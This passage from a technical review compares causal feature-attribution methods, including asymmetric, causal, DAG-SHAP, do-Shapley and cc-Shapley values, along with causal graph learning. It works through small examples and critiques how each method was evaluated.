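The older method, invariant causal prediction, returns only the features that appear in every invariant set. With a valid test at level $\alpha$, the probability that every returned feature is a parent of the target is at least $1-\alpha$. In the tobacco example it returns no features, because taxes and smoking each form an invariant set and the two sets have no feature in common.

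In *Invariant Ancestry Search*, Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022) instead combine the invariant sets that stop being invariant when any feature is removed. In the example, these sets are {tobacco tax} and {smoking}, so the method reports both features. They prove that with perfect tests the combined set contains only ancestors of the target and includes everything the older method reports. The proof assumes faithfulness, no hidden common causes and environments that none of the other variables affect, although they say some of these assumptions can be relaxed.

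The method cannot give a full list of ancestors. If radon also causes cancer but is unrelated to the tax reform, the search will leave it out. If the environment affects the target directly, for example because hospitals bought better scanners in the same year, no set is invariant and the search returns nothing.

With real data, the chance of reporting only ancestors is at least $1-\alpha$ in large samples, provided the test can detect sets that are not invariant. Suppose the reform changes the cancer rate only slightly. Comparing people with the same weight loss makes the change look even smaller, and a test with low power may not detect it. The method would then accept weight loss as an invariant set and report an effect of cancer as an ancestor. Invariant causal prediction does not have this problem, because wrongly accepting an extra set can only shorten its list. The newer method must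 also correct for testing every possible set. Ten features give 1,024 sets, so an overall level of 5% means testing each set at about 0.005%, which makes weak effects even harder to detect.

### How well graph learning works in practice

Simulations have made graph learning look easier than it is. Janssen and colleagues cite Alexander Reisach and others (2021), who found that variances in common simulations tend to grow along the causal order. If X1 has variance 1 and each later variable equals the previous one plus noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and so on, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order. Reisach's team found that sorting this way and then running ordinary regressions performed as well as some leading algorithms. After they rescaled every variable to variance 1, those algorithms failed to recover the true graph or even its equivalence class.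 In real data, a variable's variance depends on the units chosen to measure it, so it is a poor guide to causal order.

The blood-relation dataset has the same flaw. The variances of x1, x2 and x3 are 1, 9.3 and 10.3, and those of S, y and x4 are 1, 1.1 and 2.1, so every arrow runs from a variable with a smaller variance to one with a larger variance. Anyone who uses the dataset to test graph learning should rescale the columns first. Rescaling may not remove every clue to the causal order, because it does not change the share of a variable's variance that the other variables explain. In 2023 Reisach and others found that this share also tends to grow along the causal order in simulations.

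Schultheiss and Bühlmann applied ancestor regression to a standard set of real data, measurements of 11 signalling molecules in single cells under eight experimental conditions, with 707 to 913 cells in each. Researchers can also use the method to check its assumptions, because contradictory findings, such as A causing B and B causing A, are evidence against a linear model without hidden causes. In seven of the eight conditions the data violated the model, and the estimated graphs varied greatly between conditions.

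Schultheiss and Bühlmann then concentrated on the condition that fitted best, where the method found nine ancestral relations. Six agree with the network that biologists had built from earlier research, one runs in the opposite direction, and two have no counterpart in it. The biologists' network may contain mistakes, and a separate analysis that Schultheiss and Bühlmann cite supports one of the two extra relations. Even so, three disagreements out of nine is far above the theoretical error rate of 5%.

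Many datasets are also too small. Cai and Hara note that existing methods become less accurate when there are few cases per variable, and that DirectLiNGAM cannot run unless cases outnumber variables. The breast cancer data that Janssen and colleagues used had far more genes than patients, so an analyst would first have to discard most of the genes and might discard common causes. DirectLiNGAM tends to add superfluous arrows even in large samples. Cai and Hara's own method first estimates which variables are ancestors of which, then splits the variables into smaller groups and learns a graph for each. It did better than plain DirectLiNGAM in simulations with few cases and few arrows, but it keeps LiNGAM's assumptions.

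### Using Shapley values to find the graph

If Shapley values cannot reveal ancestry by themselves, they might still narrow the search for a graph. Renero, Maestre and Ochoa (2025), in *REX*, build a graph-learning method on this idea. (Causal SHAP, an attribution method, works in the other order and learns a graph before it computes its scores.) REX takes these steps:

1. Train a neural network and a set of boosted decision trees to predict each variable from all the others.
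2. Compute Shapley values on repeated subsamples, group them by size, and treat the features in the highest group as candidate parents. Keep the links that recur often enough.
3. Choose a direction for each link by regressing each variable on the other and testing whether the residual is independent.
4. Merge the graphs from the two kinds of model and remove any cycles.

Renero and colleagues justify the second step with an approximation. A Shapley value averages the gains from adding a feature to different sets of other features, and the gain is zero for any set that makes the feature independent of the target. The value is therefore roughly the typical nonzero gain multiplied by the weighted share of sets for which the feature still adds information. This assumes that the nonzero gains are about equal, which Renero and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

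Features that are not parents of the target can also have high Shapley values. In their own small simulations of a chain and a fork, X received a substantial value although it added no information about the target once Z was known. Effects of the target can score highly too. The method can also drop parents at this stage, because a model may rely on an effect instead, as the random forest did in Vowels's simulation.

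The third step sets the causal direction without using Shapley values. It applies the residual test from the coin example, with flexible regressions in place of straight lines. When effects are linear and the noise is Gaussian, both directions pass. The test also uses only two variables at a time, so a third variable that affects both can leave dependent residuals in either direction. When REX has to break a cycle, it gives priority to links whose Shapley values closely track the variable they help predict. That rule can favour the wrong arrow, since effects are often better predictors than causes. Renero and colleagues warn against reading Shapley values as causal explanations, and they assume faithfulness and no hidden common causes throughout.

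They tested REX on simulated data with 10 to 25 variables and 500 cases, and report that it outperformed leading methods across several kinds of causal relation. REX rescales every variable to variance 1 before training, so it cannot exploit the variance order directly. On the cell-signalling data, they report a precision of 0.952, meaning that 95.2% of the arrows in the learned graph were correct. They also report "no incorrect edges", which is hard to reconcile with a precision below 1 unless they count some kinds of error separately. Precision also doesn't count the arrows that a method misses, and one missing arrow can remove every ancestor upstream of it.

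## Attribution methods that use a causal graph

Learning a causal graph from data is hard, but an analyst may already have one from experiments or from knowledge of the subject. Several attribution methods take such a graph as an input. Most of them are Shapley values with a different value function or with limits on the order in which features arrive. For each method, an analyst needs to know

- whether it explains the target or the model output;
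- which features must score zero;
- how it splits credit when one cause acts through another.

A small example can answer most of this. Take x2 and x3 from the blood-relation dataset, with S still hidden:

x2 → x3 ← S → y

In the gum-chewing story, x2 is earache, x3 is gum chewing, S is smoking and y is cancer. Since x3 = x2 + S and y = S + noise, the best model is f = x3 − x2, which equals S. Neither feature affects y, so the ancestor criterion requires both to score zero.

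With two features, the Shapley formula for x2 is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12[v(\{2\}) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac12[v(\{2,3\}) - v(\{3\})].$$

When a method explains the output, v(∅) is the average output, which is 0, and v({2,3}) is x3 − x2. Only the two single-feature values differ between methods.

Marginal Shapley values replace a missing feature with draws from the whole population, which average 0. So v({2}) = −x2 and v({3}) = x3, and x2 scores −x2. Conditional Shapley values use the information that the known feature gives about the missing one. x2 on its own gives no information about S, so v({2}) = 0. S contributes about a tenth of the variance of x3, so v({3}) is about 0.10·x3. x2 then scores half of x3 − x2 − 0.10·x3, or about 0.45·x3 − 0.5·x2. Both methods give credit to x2, which is unrelated to the target.

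### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

*Causal Shapley Values* replaces observing with setting:

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)].$$

Setting x2 shifts x3 by the same amount, so the average output stays at 0. Setting x3 cuts it off from x2, so v({3}) = x3. The score of x2 is therefore

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12[(x_3 - x_2) - x_3] = -\tfrac12 x_2.$$

An actual rise in x2 would leave the output unchanged. The score is not zero because x3 is fixed first in one of the two orders, and x2 can then change the output on its own.

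A causal Shapley value is guaranteed to be zero only if no directed path leads from the feature to the model output. This applies the ancestor criterion to the output instead of the target, so a watermark or a symptom still receives credit if the model uses it.

Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values in 2020. They keep the conditional value function, $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, but allow only feature orders in which causes come before their effects. Here x2 must come first, so it adds v({2}) − v(∅) = 0, and x3 gets the whole output, x3 − x2.

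The two methods also split credit differently along a chain. *Causal Shapley Values* gives the example of a bike rental model that uses only temperature, which depends on the season. Suppose the model predicts 10 more rentals per degree, and the average temperature is 10 °C over the year, 4 °C in winter and 16 °C in autumn. On a 13 °C day in either season, the model predicts 30 more rentals than average.

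| | Winter: season | Winter: temperature | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Causal | −30 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | −60 | 90 | 60 | −30 |

Marginal values give both days the same explanation, although 13 °C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. Asymmetric values credit the season with its full effect and temperature only with the effect of its deviation from the seasonal norm. Causal values average this attribution with the one obtained when temperature comes first in the order.

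Asymmetric Shapley values can credit a feature that has no effect on the output if it shares a hidden cause with a feature that does. Suppose a genetic predisposition leads to both obesity and sleep apnoea, and a model predicts hours of sleep from apnoea alone. Obesity has no causal path to the output, so its causal Shapley value is zero. But neither feature causes the other, so the asymmetric method allows either to come first, and obesity gets credit because it is correlated with apnoea. The method would give the same scores if each condition worsened the other.

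### Scores for arrows

Some methods score the arrows of the graph before they score the features. Shapley Flow, an early example published by Jiaxuan Wang and others in 2021, divides the change in output among the pathways from the graph's sources to the output. For any cut that separates the sources from the output, the scores of the arrows crossing it add up to the whole change.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that Shapley Flow assumes only features without incoming arrows contribute anything of their own. In the two-feature example, x3's own contribution is S. If an analyst adds S to the graph as an extra source, the arrow from x2 to the output gets −x2 and the arrow from x2 to x3 gets +x2, so x2 scores zero overall.

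Sun and colleagues propose DAG-SHAP, which intervenes on arrows instead of features:

$$v(A) = E[f(X) \mid do(\text{each arrow in } A \text{ carries its value from } x)].$$

An analyst can thus fix the value that x2 passes to x3 without fixing what it passes to the output. An arrow into a feature must come before the arrows out of it. A feature's score is the sum of its outgoing arrows' scores. In the example, the arrow from x2 to x3 raises the average output by x2 and the arrow from x2 to the output lowers it by x2, whatever the order. So x2 scores zero and x3 scores x3 − x2, as with asymmetric values.

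DAG-SHAP and asymmetric values can differ when features interact. An asymmetric method always adds a cause before its effects, so the cause gets no share of a gain that appears only when the cause and an effect are both present. DAG-SHAP can add the cause's direct arrow to the output last, which gives the cause part of that gain.

Causal Integrated Gradients, from Michiels and colleagues, follows the arrows with derivatives. It moves the features from a baseline to the actual case as α goes from 0 to 1, and gives feature i

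$$R_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha + \sum_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\frac{\partial x_j}{\partial x_i}\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

The first term is the direct effect of the part of feature i that its parents do not explain. The second is its effect through its children. With a baseline of zero, x2 gets −x2 from the first term and +x2 from the second, so it scores zero again.

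Separate scores for arrows are useful when effects cancel, as with the contraceptive pill and thrombosis. Suppose half of all women take the pill and a model predicts thrombosis risk from the blood chemical and pregnancy. For a woman on the pill, DAG-SHAP gives the arrow from the pill to the chemical a score of +1 in 1,000 and the arrow from the pill to pregnancy a score of −1 in 1,000. The pill's total score is zero, but a doctor could still see both effects.

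All three arrow methods explain the model's output. They give zero credit to features with no path to that output, but they can give credit to a feature that is an effect of the target if the model uses it.

### Methods that explain the target

Yonghan Jung and others proposed do-Shapley values in 2022. The only change from causal Shapley values is that the real outcome replaces the model:

$$v(S) = E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)].$$

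In the example, setting x2, x3 or both leaves y at its average of 0. Every gain is 0, so both features score 0, as the ancestor criterion requires.

Any non-ancestor of the target scores zero, because setting it never changes the target. Jung and others require the target to come last in the graph. According to Martin and Haufe, a later version by Álvaro Parafita and others discards all non-ancestors of the target. An ancestor can also score zero, as the pill does, because its effects through the chemical and through pregnancy cancel in the average.

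Intrinsic causal contribution, which Dominik Janzing and others published in 2024, also explains the target but is global. It asks how much of the target's variance comes from the noise $\varepsilon_S$ of each set of variables:

$$v(S) = Var(Y) - E[Var(Y \mid \varepsilon_S)].$$

A variable gets credit only for the variation it adds to what comes from its causes. In the example, the noise of x2 doesn't affect y, and x3 has no noise, so both score zero. All the credit goes to S and the noise in y. A direct cause of y that only copied its own cause would also score zero, even though it is an ancestor of y. Sun and colleagues point out that a graph and observational data generally don't determine the noise terms, so the method needs stronger assumptions about the equations.

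cc-Shapley treats the feature it scores differently from the others. Martin and Haufe define the gain as

$$E[Y \mid X_j, do(X_S)] - E[Y \mid do(X_S)],$$

so the other features are set but the scored feature is only observed. With nothing else set, x2 is independent of y. With x3 set, no path from x2 to y remains, so x2 still says nothing about y and scores zero. On its own, x3 predicts y as about 0.10·x3. With x2 set, it reveals S exactly and predicts x3 − x2. The average of the two is 0.55·x3 − 0.5·x2.

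| Method | Explains | Score of x2 | Score of x3 | If x2 = 3 and x3 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Output | −x2 | x3 | −3, 4 |
| Conditional | Output | 0.45·x3 − 0.5·x2 | 0.55·x3 − 0.5·x2 | 0.31, 0.69 |
| Causal | Output | −0.5·x2 | x3 − 0.5·x2 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| Asymmetric, DAG-SHAP, Causal Integrated Gradients | Output | 0 | x3 − x2 | 0, 1 |
| cc-Shapley | Target | 0 | 0.55·x3 − 0.5·x2 | 0, 0.69 |
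| do-Shapley, intrinsic causal contribution | Target | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The proxy x3 gets credit in every row except the last. In the numerical case, the output is 1, and the scores from every method that explains the output add up to 1, but the cc-Shapley scores do not. Martin and Haufe accept this because treating all features alike would bring back either false credit for x2 or zeros for everything.

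### cc-Shapley on breakfast, body weight and proteins

The earlier breakfast example has the same structure. Carbohydrate intake C and diabetes Y both raise blood glucose G, so glucose is a collider. The cc-Shapley value of carbohydrate is zero, and that of glucose is

$$\tfrac12[P(Y{=}1 \mid G) - 0.15] + \tfrac12[P(Y{=}1 \mid G, C) - 0.15].$$

For the earlier patient with a reading of 129 after a light breakfast, the first bracket is zero and the second is 76 percentage points. Conditional Shapley values give 38 percentage points each to carbohydrate and glucose, as if a light breakfast were evidence of disease by itself. cc-Shapley still uses the breakfast to interpret the reading, but gives carbohydrate zero and glucose 38 points.

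In this graph, glucose is an effect of diabetes, so cc-Shapley violates the ancestor criterion. Martin and Haufe intend this, because they want a score that still works when the features are effects of the target. They consider it a drawback that do-Shapley and intrinsic causal contribution both give glucose a score of zero. That complaint is fair for diagnosis but not for treatment. Causal Shapley values suit neither purpose here, because they also give carbohydrate a misleading negative score when intake is high.

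In a second simulation, the affected feature is a real cause. A high body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and both raise two measures of blood sugar. Conditional Shapley values for a high BMI were negative, as if it protected against diabetes, because the two blood sugar measures are colliders. cc-Shapley restores the positive sign. It gives BMI the same score as if BMI were the only feature, since setting either blood sugar measure doesn't change BMI or diabetes.

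Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features and learned each graph with DirectLiNGAM. They checked how one feature's coefficient changed when they added a second feature to the comparison. When the second feature acted mostly as a collider, conditioning on it often changed the coefficient a lot, while setting it by intervention left the coefficient almost unchanged. The experiment directly tests whether intervening protects against collider bias, but only in systems that meet DirectLiNGAM's assumptions.

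Their real-data example uses the cell-signalling data from the section on graph learning. They kept eight proteins, sorted each concentration into three levels, and took the protein PKA as the target. They then fitted models to predict each protein from its parents in an established graph, and used these models to simulate interventions.

For the protein Jnk, ordinary Shapley values and cc-Shapley values both resembled the association of Jnk alone with PKA. PKC alone had a slightly positive association with PKA, but its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative. Ordinary Shapley values were also negative for many high values of P38. cc-Shapley gave PKC slightly positive scores and stayed closer to the single-protein associations overall.

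The paper plots these results but does not test them against a known answer. The comparison with single-feature associations can reveal distortion from colliders, but a method that reported only those associations would match them perfectly. The scores also come from data simulated with the assumed graph, so they cannot reveal an error in that graph.

### What the tests of newer methods measure

*Causal SHAP* (2025) builds something close to the ancestor criterion into its scores. It learns a graph with the PC algorithm and estimates the total effect $W_i$ of each feature on the target. It then multiplies causal Shapley values of the output by

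$$\gamma_i = \frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j |W_j|}$$

and rescales the results so that they add up to the output minus its average. A feature with no directed path to the target in the learned graph scores zero.

The weights count the size of an effect twice. If y = 2a + b and both causes are one unit above average, the method first gets 2 and 1, multiplies them by 2/3 and 1/3, and rescales the results to 2.4 and 0.6, which raises the ratio from two to four. In the two-feature example, neither feature affects y, so each weight is zero divided by zero.

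Rescaling also moves credit from effects to causes. For a non-smoker who has lost weight, the earlier cancer model predicts a risk of about 20%, 14 points above average. Even with the correct graph, weight loss scores zero, so rescaling gives all 14 points to smoking status, as if not smoking had raised the risk. If a model relies on an effect of the target, its scores cannot make sense in every case while also giving that effect zero and adding up to the output.

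On a simulated lung cancer dataset in which coffee drinking is a proxy, Causal SHAP gave coffee an attribution of zero, while standard Kernel SHAP gave it 1.95. This comparison tests causal correctness because the graph is known. But for five of the six methods, the errors reported in the paper match the sums of squared differences for smoking and stress alone, so false credit for coffee did not count against the other methods.

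On real data, the paper used an insertion test, which gives a model its features one at a time, from the highest-scoring to the lowest, and measures how well the model predicts as they are added. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP reached an AUROC of 0.8594 ± 0.0227, against 0.8589 ± 0.0244 for conditional Shapley values. The gap is far smaller than the error bars, and conditional Shapley values did slightly better on two other measures of prediction. For colorectal cancer, Causal SHAP reached 0.6271 ± 0.0190, against 0.6263 ± 0.0149 for Kernel SHAP.

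An insertion test measures only prediction. A method scores better if it ranks a predictive symptom first than if it gives that symptom zero, so applying the ancestor criterion would usually lower its score.

van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, apply asymmetric values to 845 patients with colorectal cancer. They predict relapse-free survival from gene activity, tumour stage, age, gender and tumour site. In their graph, genes affect the outcome partly through tumour stage. Their measure is the C-index, roughly the chance that a model puts two patients in the right order, which is 0.5 for guessing. The full model reached 0.754.

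| | Genes | Tumour stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley share of the C-index | 0.130 | 0.091 |
| Asymmetric Shapley share of the C-index | 0.173 | 0.062 |

Leaving out the genes lowered the C-index by only 0.023, because the other features partly replaced them. Van de Wiel and colleagues argue that this understates the genes' importance. The argument is sound, but the shift in importance from tumour stage to genes follows from the arrow they drew, and no result in the study tests that arrow. The Shapley values divide up predictive performance, and van de Wiel and colleagues warn against interpreting them causally without further assumptions. They prefer asymmetric to causal Shapley values because causal ones would require them to say why genes are correlated with features such as age, which they don't know.

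Sun and colleagues compared DAG-SHAP with four rivals on one simulated and two real datasets. These are the average errors for the neural network models:

| | Simulated | Census income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Causal | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

DAG-SHAP clearly performs best, but the researchers based the correct answers used to judge it on the same idea as the method. They split each feature with several outgoing arrows into copies with one arrow each, computed asymmetric causal Shapley values for the copies, and added them up. A method that scores each arrow separately should match these totals by design. The test shows that the software implements its definition correctly, not that the definition is right. For the two real datasets, the graph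 is also an assumption.

Michiels and colleagues used more independent standards. Their comparison with calculated effects, described earlier, tests whether a method is causally correct about the model's output. In a second test, a network predicted how far simulated cells had developed, and each method was scored on how well it ranked the regulator genes that drive development in the simulation. Causal Integrated Gradients scored 97.8 on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one 100. This tests whether a method finds upstream genes. But if the target is the simulation's clock, no gene affects it, so the ancestor criterion would give every gene zero.

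In the real blood cells, favouring upstream genes meant that fewer of the top-ranked genes responded to interferon-β. Among the 50 top-ranked genes for B cells, 63% had measurably changed their activity after exposure, compared with 98% for DeepSHAP. Michiels and colleagues explain that regulators rarely show the largest changes. DeepSHAP would better serve a biologist looking for genes that respond to interferon.

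Causal Integrated Gradients also has the more practical advantage of speed. It handled nearly 7,000 genes, while exact Shapley methods must evaluate every set of features. cc-Shapley also needs two fitted models for each feature and set, and 20 features produce more than 500,000 sets per feature.

### Root causes and direct causes

The ancestor criterion determines which features may get credit, but not how to divide it among them. The mediator dataset from xplainfi shows how much the possible divisions can differ. In this dataset, `exposure` and `direct` both affect `mediator`, and the best model is 1.5 × `mediator` + 0.5 × `direct`. When `exposure` and `direct` are both 1 and `mediator` has exactly the value they predict, 1.4, the output is 2.6 above average.

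| | Exposure | Direct | Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Causal, do-Shapley | 0.6 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| cc-Shapley | 0.6 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| Asymmetric, DAG-SHAP, Causal Integrated Gradients | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0 |

Marginal values assign all credit to the variables that act directly on the output. The methods in the last row trace credit back to the root causes, so the mediator gets credit only for what its own noise adds, which is zero here. Causal Shapley values fall in between because exposure comes before the mediator in half of the orders.

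Globally, intrinsic causal contribution also attributes most of the variance of y to the roots, with 40% for exposure and 54% for direct. The mediator gets only 6% because it inherits most of its variation from those two.

None of these splits shows the effect of intervening on each feature. Raising the mediator by 1 would raise y by 1.5, even though three methods give it a score of zero here. The total effects of the three features, at their values in this case, are 1.2, 1.4 and 2.1. They add up to 4.7 instead of 2.6 because the effect of exposure passes through the mediator and so counts twice. Any method whose scores must add up to the output needs a convention for dividing this overlap.

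The best convention depends on who can act. A regulator who can limit exposure needs to know that exposure matters, and marginal values don't show this. A drug company that can block the mediator gets little help from a method that assigns the mediator a value of zero. Estimates of total effects would be more useful to both. Sun and colleagues reply that average effects can't explain a single prediction when features interact, because the joint effect still has to be divided among the features. This is true, but someone choosing an intervention may not need to divide it.

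*Causal Shapley Values* also cites psychological research on how people assign responsibility. In a chain of events over time, people tend to blame the root cause, which favours asymmetric scores. In other settings they seem to imagine several possible orders, which favours symmetric ones. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that their method may give too little credit to relevant variables in the middle of a chain.

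### When the graph is wrong

Adding a false arrow with no effect can change some scores. Suppose a model computes the exclusive-or of two fair coins, coded as 0 and 1. When the output is 1, which is 1/2 above average, each feature gets 1/4. *Causal Shapley Values* adds an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second. Causal Shapley values stay the same, but asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2 because the second feature now always comes last. DAG-SHAP scores become 1/6 and 1/3 because the method allows three orders, and the second feature completes the pair in two of them.

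Michiels and colleagues measured the damage from graph errors on a larger scale by corrupting the arrows among the regulators in their simulated cells. The score was 97.8 with the correct graph.

| Share of arrows affected | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Reversed arrows did the most harm, and false arrows did little. Michiels and colleagues suggest that a false arrow carries no signal, so the model of each gene learns to ignore it. This can protect an analyst only if the two variables are otherwise unrelated. In the sleep example, obesity and apnoea are correlated through their shared genetic cause. If the graph had a false arrow from obesity to apnoea, the model of apnoea would use that correlation, and causal Shapley values would start to credit obesity.

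Reversals can also be impossible to detect from observational data, as with the chain and the fork. Suppose the analyst in the two-feature example believes that x3 causes x2. The asymmetric method then adds x3 first and attributes only 0.10·x3 to it. The unrelated feature x2 gets the remaining 0.90·x3 − x2 instead of zero.

Methods that explain the target can also give wrong scores when the graph is wrong. Suppose the analyst does not know about S and draws arrows from both features to y, as well as the correct one from x2 to x3. Under this graph, setting x3 appears to change y by the same amount, and setting x2 as well appears to subtract x2. do-Shapley gives x2 a score of −0.5·x2 and x3 a score of x3 − 0.5·x2, the same as causal Shapley values of the output. cc-Shapley also gives x2 a score of −0.5·x2. Getting the correct scores of zero for x2 and x3 depended on knowing that a hidden variable,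 not x3, caused the association between x3 and y. In this case, a simple independence test would at least raise doubts about the graph, because x2 and y are independent, and the false graph allows that only if the direct effect of x2 on y exactly cancels its effect through x3.
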